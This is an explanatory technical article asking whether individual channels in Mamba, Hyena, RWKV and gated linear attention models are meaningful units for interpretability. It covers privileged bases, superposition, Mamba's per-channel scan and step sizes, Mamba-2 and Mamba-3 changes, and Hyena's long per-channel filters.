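# Per-channel sequence mixing in Mamba, Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention: are single channels meaningful units?

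## What is a channel, and what would make it a privileged unit?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A channel is one position in that list. Most language models today are transformers, which move information between tokens by an operation called attention. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba, Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention are families of models that replace attention with operations whose computation grows in proportion to the length or only slightly faster. All four carry information forward through the text channel by channel, so one channel can retain information from hundreds of tokens ago while the next one loses it within ten.

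Interpretability researchers have to choose which parts of a network to study, and in a layer with a few thousand channels, the channels seem like an obvious choice. They may be real units of the network's computation, or only the axes along which engineers happened to store the numbers. The answer depends partly on what "channel" refers to and partly on what one would accept as evidence.

### Mixing along the text and mixing within a token

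For a given text, a layer's activations form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each channel. The most important such grid is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) defines as the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, performs its computation, and multiplies the result by another matrix before adding it back. The stream is hundreds of channels wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Mamba and RWKV keep this arrangement and change the computation inside the layer.

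A layer can combine numbers across tokens or across channels. *Toeplitz Neural Network for Sequence Modeling* (2023) calls these token mixing and channel mixing, and RWKV's block has two halves named time-mixing and channel-mixing. In a transformer, the channel mixer is a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). *BatchParScale* (2026) defines the MLP as applying the same map to every token's vector, with no exchange between positions. Attention moves information between positions, so it is the sequence mixer.

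Attention works in units called heads. For each token, a head computes a value vector $v$, which is the material to pass on, and a set of weights $\alpha$ that fix how much of each earlier token's value to take. Channel $c$ of the head's result at token $t$ is

$$o_{t,c} = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_{s,c}.$$

The attention weight has no channel index $c$. If a head gives weight 0.7 to the token three places back, every number in that token's value vector, often 64 or 128 of them, is multiplied by 0.7. The heads in a transformer layer have different weights, but within a head the same weight applies to every value channel. This is because attention computes the weight from the dot product of the receiving token's query vector and the earlier token's key vector, and a dot product is a single number.

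Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, compare this formula with one in which the weight is a vector with an entry for each channel. In their model, the part of the weight that depends on distance is $e^{-(t-s)w_c}$, where $w_c$ is a non-negative number learned separately for each channel. A token 100 places back keeps about 37 percent of its original weight when $w_c = 0.01$, but less than 0.01 percent when $w_c = 0.1$.

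*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) runs a separate recurrence, or scan, on each channel. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) gives each channel its own long filter, with a window that fades at a different rate in different channels.

The number of channels that share the same sequence-mixing parameters is a design choice. Dao and Gu (2024) call this number the head dimension in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2. It is 1 in the original Mamba and typically 64 or 128 in Mamba-2, where the whole head shares a single decay factor, the number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old state at each token. Even in the original Mamba, the channels are not completely separate, because they all share the parameters that correspond to attention's keys and queries.

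### Four things called "channel"

The literature uses "channel" inconsistently enough to cause misreadings. The overview diagram in the Mamba paper has five channels, each with a private memory of four numbers, so the layer's state holds twenty numbers. *PerfMamba* (2025) calls the size of that private memory, four in this example, "the number of state channels". *LongMamba* (2025) uses "hidden state channels" for the five channels themselves. These similar phrases refer to different axes of the same state.

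Mamba also has two vectors per token that are easy to confuse. The block first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that typically doubles its width, and the scan runs on the widened vector, whose coordinates are the inner channels. Inner channel 300 has no special tie to channel 300 of the residual stream, because the matrix can combine all the residual channels into each inner channel. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) calls every dimension of a token's feature vector a channel.

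Linear attention adds another pair. Its state is a matrix $S$ with $K$ rows and $V$ columns, and each token adds the product of its key and value vectors:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t.$$

Each row of the state matrix corresponds to a key channel, which is part of the address where the model stores something, and each column corresponds to a value channel, which is part of the stored content. Earlier versions shrank the whole matrix by one fixed factor at each token. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) replaced that factor with a gate that depends on the input. In Kimi Delta Attention, a more recent relative, the gate is a vector, and each key channel decays at its own rate, according to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026). *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) transposes the state matrix, so the decay multiplies from the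 right instead of the left, but it still acts on the key axis.

| Sense of "channel" | Where it lives | How many | Example of the usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream channel | The vector per token that every layer reads from and adds to | The model's width | *A Survey of RWKV* |
| Inner channel | The widened vector inside a Mamba block | Typically twice the width | *LongMamba* |
| State entry | The private memory of one inner channel | $N$ for each inner channel | *PerfMamba* |
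| Key channel, value channel | The rows and columns of a matrix-shaped state | $K$ and $V$ for each head | *Gated DeltaNet-2* |

The meaning of "per-channel" depends on whether the channels are keys or values. When each key channel has its own decay, a value channel has no single memory length, because its column of the memory has one entry per key channel and each entry fades at that key channel's rate. All value channels of a head still share one weight for each pair of tokens, as in ordinary attention. In Dao and Gu's correspondence, Mamba's inner channels match the value channels, so "each channel has its own decay" refers to value channels in Mamba but key channels in gated linear attention. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) describes a newer design, Gated DeltaNet-2, as having an erase gate with an entry for each key channel and a write gate with an entry for each value channel,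 and calls both "channel-wise".

### Axes, rotations and the privileged basis

If we turn the axes so that the first one points along the two-channel vector (3, 4), the vector becomes (5, 0). Its length and what it represents stay the same, but the values in its individual channels change. A set of axes is called a basis, and a turn like this one, which mixes channels and preserves lengths, is called a rotation, written as a matrix $R$ with $R^{\top}R = I$.

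The residual stream of a transformer tolerates any rotation. Suppose one layer adds $W_{\text{out}}h$ to the stream and a later layer reads the stream through $W_{\text{in}}$. Replace the first matrix with $RW_{\text{out}}$ and the second with $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$. Their combined effect is

$$W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}RW_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}},$$

exactly as before. Do the same to every matrix that touches the stream and the model gives the same output for every text, although each channel now holds different numbers. (This sets aside a small complication from the normalization step at the start of each layer.) Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis, and that it doesn't make much sense to study its coordinates one at a time.

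The argument fails where the network applies a nonlinear function to each channel separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No adjustment of the neighbouring matrices can correct this for all inputs, so the axes matter to the computation. The 2021 paper calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture encourages the features a network represents to line up with the axes, and researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for a coordinate in such a basis. According to the paper, the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations in a transformer have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, queries, keys and values do not.

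The newer models are interesting because they add another operation to that list. Multiplying one key channel by 0.9 and its neighbour by 0.5 also gives a result that depends on where the axes lie, and these models do this to vectors whose axes are arbitrary in ordinary attention.

### Features and superposition

In this field, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the vector space, though that direction may or may not coincide with an axis. If every feature had its own axis, one could understand a layer by examining its neurons one by one. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

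Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, since each active feature looks slightly like several others. This interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

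They showed the effect in a network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A plane has only two axes, so five features can't each have their own, however the axes are chosen.

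### Four tests of privilege

To call a channel privileged can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

The algebraic test is whether rotating the axes would change the function the network computes, even after the neighbouring matrices are adjusted to compensate. We can determine this from the architecture alone, without running the model. The test applies to the whole set of axes and does not single out any particular channel.

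The statistical test measures whether activity concentrates on the axes. If features point in random directions, each one spreads over all the channels. In a vector with 1,280 channels, a feature's component along any one channel is then about a thirty-sixth of the feature's length, and the channel values should look like draws from a bell curve. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, checked this with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, which equals 3 for a bell curve. A higher value points to a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out. In a transformer with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-channel residual stream, kurtosis was far above 3, and 20 to 60 channels in a typical layer reached extreme values. Randomly rotating the same activations brought kurtosis down to almost exactly 3.

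By the algebraic argument, those channels should not have differed from any other direction. To test this, the researchers trained a version of the model whose normalization step gives the same result in any rotated basis. Rotating its weights barely changed the prediction error, yet this version also had the heavy tails. The residual stream can therefore fail the algebraic test and pass the statistical one. The researchers tentatively attributed the heavy tails to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions.

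A causal test removes a channel, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures the effect on the network. Removing any part of a network usually does some harm, so a channel passes only if removing it does more harm, or a different kind of harm, than removing a random direction of similar size. A channel with large activations can still fail, since one that equals 50 on every token can be replaced by its average with no effect.

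The semantic test is whether a single readable description covers the cases in which the channel is active. Most people have this test in mind when they ask what a channel "means". Elhage and colleagues regard a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking this question about a neuron, but they warn that it does not guarantee that the answer is yes.

Their toy networks show how little it guarantees. They gave a network ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden neurons with ReLU, and asked it to reproduce its input. At each setting they trained 1,000 copies and examined the best. The architecture never changed, so the algebraic test gave the same verdict every time. Only the frequency of the features varied:

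- When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron stood for one feature.
- Between about 20 and 50 percent, the three most important features had a neuron each and the next three shared two neurons.
- Between 5 and 8 percent, the network packed eight features into its five neurons, and all five neurons were polysemantic.
- At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

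Five neurons form ten pairs. If each pair represents a different feature, each neuron helps represent four features, and deleting that neuron would damage those four but not the other six. The neuron would pass the causal test without having a single meaning.

A weakness of this toy network, as its designers point out, is that its task gives it no use for the ReLU, and the network avoids using it where possible. They then studied a network that had to compute absolute values, which requires the ReLU, and found that it could also do this in superposition.

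There was more reason to expect neurons in real transformers to be meaningful units. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that MLP neurons have an activation function that should pull features onto the axes, and that they outnumber residual-stream channels about four to one. They still struggled to form hypotheses about most of these neurons. The exception was a group about 5 percent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. A 2023 update to the paper cited further evidence from Black and colleagues that typical neurons in transformer language models are polysemantic.

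## How does Mamba run a separate scan in each channel?

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks that share the same layout, with no attention or separate MLP layers. Whether its channels pass the algebraic test depends on which operations in the block act on each channel separately.

In *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, a guide for interpretability researchers, Danielle and Paulo use a Mamba model with 370 million parameters as their example. Its residual stream has 1,024 channels, which every block widens to 2,048 inner channels.

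### The block, step by step

1. Two matrices each turn the normalized residual vector into 2,048 numbers. One result, $x$, goes on towards the scan. The other, $z$, waits until step 5.
2. A short convolution replaces each channel of $x$ with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current token and the three before it. Every channel has its own four weights and a bias.
3. The SiLU function, $u/(1+e^{-u})$, acts on each channel separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.
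4. The scan combines the current token with a memory of all earlier ones and produces an output $y$.
5. The block multiplies each channel of $y$ by the SiLU of the same channel of $z$. This is the gate, which can nearly silence a channel at one token and amplify it at the next.
6. A last matrix turns the 2,048 gated numbers back into 1,024, and the block adds them to the residual stream.

The matrices in steps 1 and 6 combine channels freely and hold most of the parameters. In the 370-million-parameter model, they have about 6.3 million weights per block, compared with fewer than 0.4 million for everything in between.

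The short convolution reaches back only three tokens and the gate doesn't reach back at all, so information from older tokens has to come through the scan. Gu and Dao showed how much the scan matters with a task in which a model must reproduce a few tokens scattered at random among filler. A Mamba block whose scan treated every token alike got 56.4 percent right despite having the gate, while one whose scan could respond to the token got 99.8 percent.

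### What each channel stores

Each inner channel has a private memory of 16 numbers, its state entries. Let $h_t[c,n]$ be entry $n$ of channel $c$ after token $t$. The scan updates it by

$$h_t[c,n] = e^{\Delta_t[c]\,A[c,n]}\;h_{t-1}[c,n] + \Delta_t[c]\,B_t[n]\,x_t[c].$$

The first term is what remains of the old state, and the second is what the current token writes. The output is a weighted sum of the 16 entries, plus a direct path that bypasses the memory:

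$$y_t[c] = \sum_{n} C_t[n]\,h_t[c,n] + D[c]\,x_t[c].$$

| Quantity | What it does | Belongs to | Changes with the token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_t[c]$ | Step size: sets how much the channel forgets and writes | One channel | Yes |
| $A[c,n]$ | Sets how fast each entry fades for a given step size | One channel | No |
| $D[c]$ | Scales the direct path from input to output | One channel | No |
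| $B_t[n]$ | Sets how strongly the token writes to entry $n$ | All channels | Yes |
| $C_t[n]$ | Sets how strongly the output draws on entry $n$ | All channels | Yes |

$B$ and $C$ play the same roles as the key and query in attention. $A$ is always negative and $\Delta$ always positive, so the exponential is between 0 and 1 and old contents can't grow. Gu and Dao initialize the 16 values of $A$ in each channel to −1, −2 and so on down to −16. With a step size of 0.1, the first entry then keeps about 90 percent of its contents at each token and the last keeps about 20 percent. One channel can therefore hold several records of the same signal that fade at different speeds.

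The term "step size" comes from control theory, where equations like these describe a system that changes continuously in time. $\Delta$ is the length of time for which the system receives a given input. In Mamba, this length depends on the token:

$$\Delta_t[c] = \operatorname{softplus}\Big(b[c] + \sum_{r=1}^{R} U[c,r] \sum_{c'} V[r,c']\,x_t[c']\Big).$$

The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^u)$, turns any number into a positive one. The matrix $V$ compresses the whole inner vector into $R$ numbers (64 in the 370-million-parameter model), and $U$ expands them into one number per channel. The bias $b[c]$ sets the channel's step size when the token's contribution is zero. Gu and Dao initialize it so that step sizes start between 0.001 and 0.1. Later papers often shorten the formula. For example, *SSDi8* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives a single matrix product without the softplus or the bias.

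### Large steps overwrite, small steps preserve

In a simple example, one channel has one state entry, with $A = -1$, $B = C = x = 1$ and $D = 0$. The state starts at zero, and three tokens arrive with step sizes 0.1, 2 and 0.1.

| Token | Step size | Fraction of old state kept | Carried over | Written | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.014 | 2 | 2.01 |
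| 3 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.82 | 0.1 | 1.92 |

The three tokens supply the same input, but the second accounts for 94 percent of the final state. Its large step size erased most of the first token's contribution and added a large one. The third token's small step size kept nine tenths of the resulting state and added little. Because the step size controls both erasing the old state and adding new input, a channel can't clear its state at a token without also giving that token's input a large weight.

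This resembles the gates of older recurrent networks. Gu and Dao prove that with one state entry, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the scan becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t,$$

where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The new state is then an average of the old state and the input.

That result uses the update rule printed in the Mamba paper, which differs from the one in the released code. The printed rule multiplies the input by $(e^{\Delta A}-1)/A$ times $B$, and the code multiplies it by $\Delta B$, as in the equation above. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the latest version of the architecture, documents the mismatch and gives the first derivation of the code's rule. The two rules nearly agree when $\Delta A$ is small, as the same team explains in a blog post, *Mamba-3 Part 2*.

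The printed rule writes 0.095 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.86 at a step size of 2, where the code's rule writes 0.1 and 2. With the printed rule, the three states in the example become 0.10, 0.88 and 0.89, and this channel's state can never exceed the largest input it has received. The code's rule doesn't have this limit, so a large step amplifies the token as well as erasing the past.

Gu and Dao measured how much the changing step size contributes by training models of about 350 million parameters and comparing their perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text (lower is better). With $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ all fixed, perplexity was 10.93. It fell to 10.15 when only $B$ varied with the token, to 9.98 when only $C$ did, and to 9.81 when only the step size $\Delta$ did. The step size therefore helped most on its own, but letting all three vary lowered perplexity to 8.71, about twice the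 improvement from $\Delta$ alone.

### Separate memories, shared controls

Kim and colleagues describe Mamba-1 as a model in which each channel independently follows its own state space model. This is accurate for the state, since $h_t[c,n]$ depends on $h_{t-1}[c,n]$ and on no other entry of the state. But the step size, $B$ and $C$ all depend on the entire inner vector. If we change channel 7 at one token and leave the other 2,047 channels alone, channel 300 may get a different step size at that token. If so, its state will decay by a different amount, and the difference will carry over to later tokens.

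The same dependence adds communication when engineers split a Mamba layer across two GPUs. Dao and Gu explain that each GPU can hold half the inner channels and run those channels' scans without communicating. But the GPUs have to exchange results before the scans start, because computing $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ takes all the channels, and again after the output projection. This makes two exchanges per block, whereas an attention layer needs one.

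The step sizes also can't all vary separately. In the 370-million-parameter model, the 2,048 step sizes depend on the token only through the 64 numbers that $V$ produces. Gu and Dao's original design used only one number for all channels, because they reasoned that every channel should ignore an irrelevant token. In their experiments, a fixed step size gave a perplexity of 9.12. Making it depend on one number computed from the token gave 8.97, and using 64 numbers gave 8.71. Finer control over the channels therefore helped, but it required about 3 percent more parameters.

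Enlarging a channel's private memory also helps little unless the shared controls, $B$ and $C$, vary with the token. When Gu and Dao enlarged it from 1 entry to 16 with $B$ and $C$ fixed, perplexity fell only from 9.88 to 9.81. When $B$ and $C$ varied with the token, the same change lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71. With fixed $B$ and $C$, the entries in a channel receive the same signal in fixed proportions and differ only in how fast they fade. Varying $B$ and $C$ lets the model write different tokens to different entries and read them back selectively.

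### Every channel has its own attention matrix

Mamba can process a long text in parallel during training because each update in the scan only multiplies the old state by one number and adds another. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to a single update of the same kind. In the worked example, tokens 2 and 3 together multiply the state by 0.122 and add 1.91. A GPU can therefore merge the updates for neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, instead of applying them one at a time.

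Expanding the updates all the way back to the first token gives a formula for how much each earlier token contributes. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, used it to rewrite the scan as a form of attention. Starting from an empty memory, and leaving out the direct path through $D$, the output of channel $c$ is

$$y_t[c] = \sum_{s\le t} \alpha_{t,s}[c]\;x_s[c],$$

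$$\alpha_{t,s}[c] = \sum_n C_t[n]\,\exp\Big(A[c,n]\sum_{k=s+1}^{t}\Delta_k[c]\Big)\,\Delta_s[c]\,B_s[n].$$

Reading the second formula from the right, token $s$ writes to entry $n$, the contents fade by an amount that depends on all the step sizes since then, and token $t$ reads what is left. For the three tokens in the example, the weights are

$$\alpha = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.014 & 2 & 0\\ 0.012 & 1.81 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

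The third row adds up to the final state, 1.92. A neighbouring channel whose step size was 0.1 at all three tokens would have 0.08, 0.09 and 0.1 in its third row, so its output would draw on the three tokens almost equally. In ordinary attention, two value channels in the same head can't differ in this way. Mamba's weights also don't have to add up to 1, and they can be negative because $B$ and $C$ can be negative.

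A small vision model built on Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own attention matrix, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads. Each channel's matrix is a sum of $N$ inner matrices, one per state entry, so Ali and colleagues estimate that a typical Mamba layer has roughly $100N$ times as many attention matrices as a transformer layer.

A layer of the 370-million-parameter model has 32,768 inner matrices, but the channels are less varied than that number suggests. Only $A$ and $\Delta$ differ between channels, as Ali and colleagues also note. For a given state entry $n$, the product $C_t[n]B_s[n]$ is the same in every channel. The matrices therefore come from 16 shared patterns of token matches, one for each state entry, and each channel rescales those patterns with its own step sizes and decay.

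The formula can also mislead because the weights $\alpha$ depend on the input. Changing $x_s$ changes the step size, $B$ and $C$ at token $s$, so it changes both the weights and the values they multiply. The matrix also leaves out the short convolution and the gate.

Ali and colleagues used the matrices to find which parts of an image a vision model relied on, with results comparable to those for transformers of similar size. One of their two methods averaged the matrices over all the channels in a layer. That this method worked shows that the average matrix carries useful information, but single channels could still be uninterpretable.

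### Mamba-2 gives each head one decay

In Mamba-2, the channels of a head share one decay because each head has a single step size and a single value of $A$. The memory of a head with $P$ channels is a matrix $H_t$ with $N$ rows and $P$ columns, which changes by

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t^{\top}, \qquad a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}.$$

This removes two kinds of variety. Channels in the same head no longer differ in how fast they forget, and neither do the entries within one channel, which in Mamba-1 could fade at 16 different speeds. The attention weight becomes

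$$\alpha_{t,s} = (C_t^{\top}B_s)\,\Delta_s \prod_{k=s+1}^{t} a_k,$$

with no channel index. A layer with 2,048 inner channels and heads of 64 has 32 of these matrices, where Mamba-1 has 2,048. The short convolution and the gate still act on each channel separately, which limits the changes of basis the block permits.

Dao and Gu made the change for speed. GPUs have special hardware for multiplying matrices, but Mamba-1's scan can't use it because every channel needs different decay factors. With one decay per head, most of the work becomes matrix multiplication and runs two to eight times faster. The speedup made larger memories practical, and Kim and colleagues put the usual size at 64 to 128 entries per channel, up from 16.

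Dao and Gu expected sharing the decay to reduce the model's expressive power slightly. Their Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 6.09, against 6.22 for an original Mamba model of about the same size trained on the same amount of text. Mamba-2 also had other improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing the decay. On a task that requires recalling many stored pairs, Mamba-2 did much better even when both models had 16 entries per channel, but Dao and Gu couldn't say which change was responsible. Lahoti and colleagues, however, write that Mamba-2 performs worse than the original Mamba when the two are equally efficient at generating text. Still, a model can evidently do well at language without a separate decay in each channel.

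What the heads share mattered more. Mamba-2 keeps the original arrangement, in which all channels share $B$ and $C$ but have their own values. Dao and Gu compared this with alternatives that had the same total memory and nearly the same number of parameters. At about 125 million parameters, the original arrangement had a perplexity of 11.66, compared with 12.06 when each head had its own $B$ and $C$ and about 12.6 in two versions where the heads shared their values.

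Mamba-2 also computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ directly from the block's input instead of from the inner channels, so changing inner channel 7 just before the scan has no effect on the memory of channel 300 in the same block. In this respect Mamba-2's channels are more independent than Mamba-1's, although they are less distinct from one another. They still affect one another slightly at the end of the block, where a normalization step rescales groups of channels together.

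The grouping is visible in the activations of a trained model. While looking for ways to store Mamba-2's numbers in 8 bits, Kim and colleagues examined the input to the scan in a model with 8 billion parameters. The typical size of the values differed by up to a factor of five between heads but was fairly consistent within each head. They found no clear pattern when they treated the channels as one long list instead of arranging them by head.

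### Mamba-3 rotates the memory and drops the short convolution

Mamba-3 keeps one decay per head and changes the update in three ways. In the first, each token writes a mixture of its own contribution and the previous token's:

$$H_t = a_t\big(H_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t\,M_{t-1}\big) + \lambda_t\,\Delta_t\,M_t, \qquad M_t = B_t x_t^{\top}.$$

The model computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the token. Setting it to 1 gives back Mamba-2. Because the update now combines neighbouring tokens, Lahoti and colleagues could remove the short convolution, which many researchers had considered essential. At 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 had a perplexity of 15.72 without the convolution and a slightly worse 15.85 with it. The result also depended on learned constants that Mamba-3 adds to $B$ and $C$, since perplexity rose to 16.49 without them. The convolution had separate weights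 for every channel, whereas the new update mixes neighbouring tokens with the same weights throughout a head.

The second change lets the state rotate as well as fade. A rotating state can track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. If it turns 180 degrees at every 1 and stays put at every 0, it points one way for even and the opposite way for odd. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 can't do this, because they multiply the state by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks it but never reverses it. Mamba-3 groups the state entries in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token. Lahoti and colleagues prove that rotating $B$ and $C$ by the accumulated angles gives the same output, so the change takes little compute. On the even-or-odd task, where guessing scores about zero, Mamba-3 scored 100 percent, Mamba-2 scored 0.9 percent, and Mamba-3 without the rotation scored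 2.3 percent.

The third change is optional and uses idle hardware. When a Mamba model generates text, the GPU spends most of its time moving the memory in and out of storage, and does about 2.5 arithmetic operations for each byte moved. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte when multiplying matrices. Lahoti and colleagues therefore let each token write with four versions of $B$ and read with four versions of $C$, which adds arithmetic without enlarging the memory. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity was 10.47 for Mamba-2, 10.35 for Mamba-3 with the first two changes and 10.24 with all three.

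Lahoti and colleagues call this variant "multi-input, multi-output", but one channel's input still never enters another channel's memory. To save parameters, they multiply each channel's input by four learned constants instead of computing four separate inputs. If these constants are $w[p,1]$ to $w[p,4]$ for channel $p$, and $B_t^{(1)}$ to $B_t^{(4)}$ are the four versions of $B$, the token adds

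$$\Delta_t\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{4} w[p,r]\,B_t^{(r)}\Big)\,x_t[p]$$

to that channel's column of the memory, leaving aside the mixing with the previous token. The bracket is a blend of the four keys in proportions specific to channel $p$. Two channels in the same head forget at the same rate, but they can now write to different state entries at the same token, which neither Mamba-1 nor Mamba-2 allows.

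## What do Hyena, RWKV and gated linear attention do per channel?

In Mamba, how fast a channel forgets depends on the text. In Hyena, it depends only on distance, because each channel has its own curve of weights, which is fixed after training. Early versions of RWKV also used fixed curves, but later versions made them depend on the text. Those later versions and gated linear attention attach the decay to a different axis of the memory, so a single channel's decay has to be interpreted differently.

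### Hyena: a long filter for each channel

Hyena's main operation is a convolution, like the short one in Mamba but reaching much further back. The weights depend only on distance, and the list of weights is called the filter. For channel $c$ with filter $h[c]$ and input $u[c]$,

$$(h * u)_t[c] = \sum_{s\le t} h_{t-s}[c]\,u_s[c].$$

The filter has a weight for every distance up to the length of the text, so one layer can connect tokens that are thousands of places apart.

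Learning all these weights separately would be expensive. With 1,000 channels and texts of 8,000 tokens, one set of filters would need eight million parameters. *Hyena Hierarchy* uses a small neural network to generate the weights instead. The network takes an encoding of the distance $t$ and returns one number $f_t[c]$ for each channel, which the layer multiplies by a window that fades with distance:

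$$h_t[c] = \big(e^{-\gamma_c t} + b\big)\, f_t[c].$$

The fading rate $\gamma_c$ differs between channels, which pushes their filters towards different lengths. The constant $b$ lets a filter keep some weight at long distances. The network uses sine functions, so its output can change quickly with distance. For example, a filter could skip the last four tokens and pick out the one before them. Each channel has its own filter, but all the filters in a layer are computed from the same hidden units of the network, so they are not fully independent.

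A convolution alone gives a filler word the same weight as an important word at the same distance. Hyena therefore alternates convolutions with gates, which multiply each channel by a number computed from the token. The layer first computes three vectors for each token, $v$, $x^1$ and $x^2$, with a short convolution on each. The order-2 operator then has two rounds of filtering and gating:

$$y_t[c] = x^2_t[c] \sum_{s\le t} h^2_{t-s}[c]\; x^1_s[c] \sum_{r\le s} h^1_{s-r}[c]\; v_r[c].$$

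A final matrix combines the channels of $y$ before the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The design allows any number of rounds, but *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives two as the usual choice.

Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, work with a simpler form in which the first filter is short and counts as part of computing $v$. If we write $k$ for the first gate and $q$ for the second, by analogy with attention, the operator becomes

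$$y_t[c] = q_t[c] \sum_{s\le t} h_{t-s}[c]\,k_s[c]\,v_s[c].$$

Suppose a channel's filter is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at distances 0, 1 and 2. Three tokens have $k$ equal to 1, 0 and 2 and $v$ equal to 3, 5 and 1, and $q$ is 1 at the third token. The output at the third token is 2 + 0 + 0.75 = 2.75. The second token has the largest $v$ but adds nothing to the output, because its gate $k$ is 0.

The query number $q_t[c]$ multiplies the whole sum, so it can zero out or amplify the channel's output but can't change the relative weights of earlier tokens, whereas a query in attention can. A Hyena layer has to combine several channels whose gates respond to different things to look up a token by its content. A Mamba channel is better able to weight earlier tokens differently because it has 16 state entries, and the query can give each a different weight.

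Combining channels evidently works. In associative recall, a model receives a list of pairs, then the first half of one pair, and must output the second half. *Hyena Hierarchy* reports that on sequences of 30,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model reached 100 percent accuracy, while an early RWKV model reached 12.4 percent. At 131,000 tokens, the scores were 97.2 and 2.3 percent. Hyena also came close to a transformer at predicting text, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1 at 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens.

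### Filters shared by heads and groups

Hyena has a practical weakness when it generates text. A Mamba channel summarizes the past in 16 numbers, but an arbitrary filter has no such summary, so Hyena has to go back over the whole text for each new token. Massaroli and colleagues addressed this by replacing each trained filter with a sum of $d$ terms that fade and may oscillate:

$$h_t \approx \sum_{n=1}^{d} R_n\,\lambda_n^{\,t-1}.$$

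A recurrence with $d$ state entries can compute this sum. In a model with 154 million parameters, using this recurrence with $d=16$ lowered accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 43.2 to 43.1 percent. With $d=8$, accuracy fell to zero.

They also found that the filters became simpler during training, in the sense that fewer terms were enough to approximate them. This raised the question of whether every channel needs its own filter. In their alternative, MultiHyena, the layer divides its channels into heads, and each head has one filter. Writing $q_t$, $k_s$ and $v_s$ for a head's vectors, the output is

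$$y_t = \sum_{s\le t} h_{t-s}\,\big(q_t^{\top}k_s\big)\,v_s.$$

All value channels in the head now share the same weight on token $s$. This weight is the product of a query-key match, as in attention, and a learned function of distance.

MultiHyena, with eight filters per layer instead of one per channel, had a perplexity of 8.7 after training on 300 billion tokens, compared with 9.3 for both the original Hyena and a transformer of similar size. This doesn't show that separate filters are useless, because MultiHyena also uses the query to select among earlier tokens and gives each head a much larger memory. Massaroli and colleagues prove that one MultiHyena layer can solve associative recall with $s$ different symbols at a width that grows roughly as $\sqrt{s}\log s$.

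StripedHyena 2, a later model in the same family, provides a cleaner test. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, assigned one filter to each group of channels but kept the gates separate:

$$y_t[c] = q_t[c]\sum_{s\le t} h^{G}_{t-s}\,k_s[c]\,v_s[c] \qquad \text{for every channel } c \text{ in group } G.$$

The reason for sharing filters, as with Mamba-2's shared decay, was speed, since sharing lets a GPU use matrix multiplication. Two models with 7 billion parameters, one with a filter for every channel and one with a filter for every 16 channels, showed no significant difference in convergence when trained on 400 billion tokens of DNA. Groups of more than 64 channels caused a small loss of quality, more visible in smaller models. DNA has only a few letters, so the result may not carry over to language.

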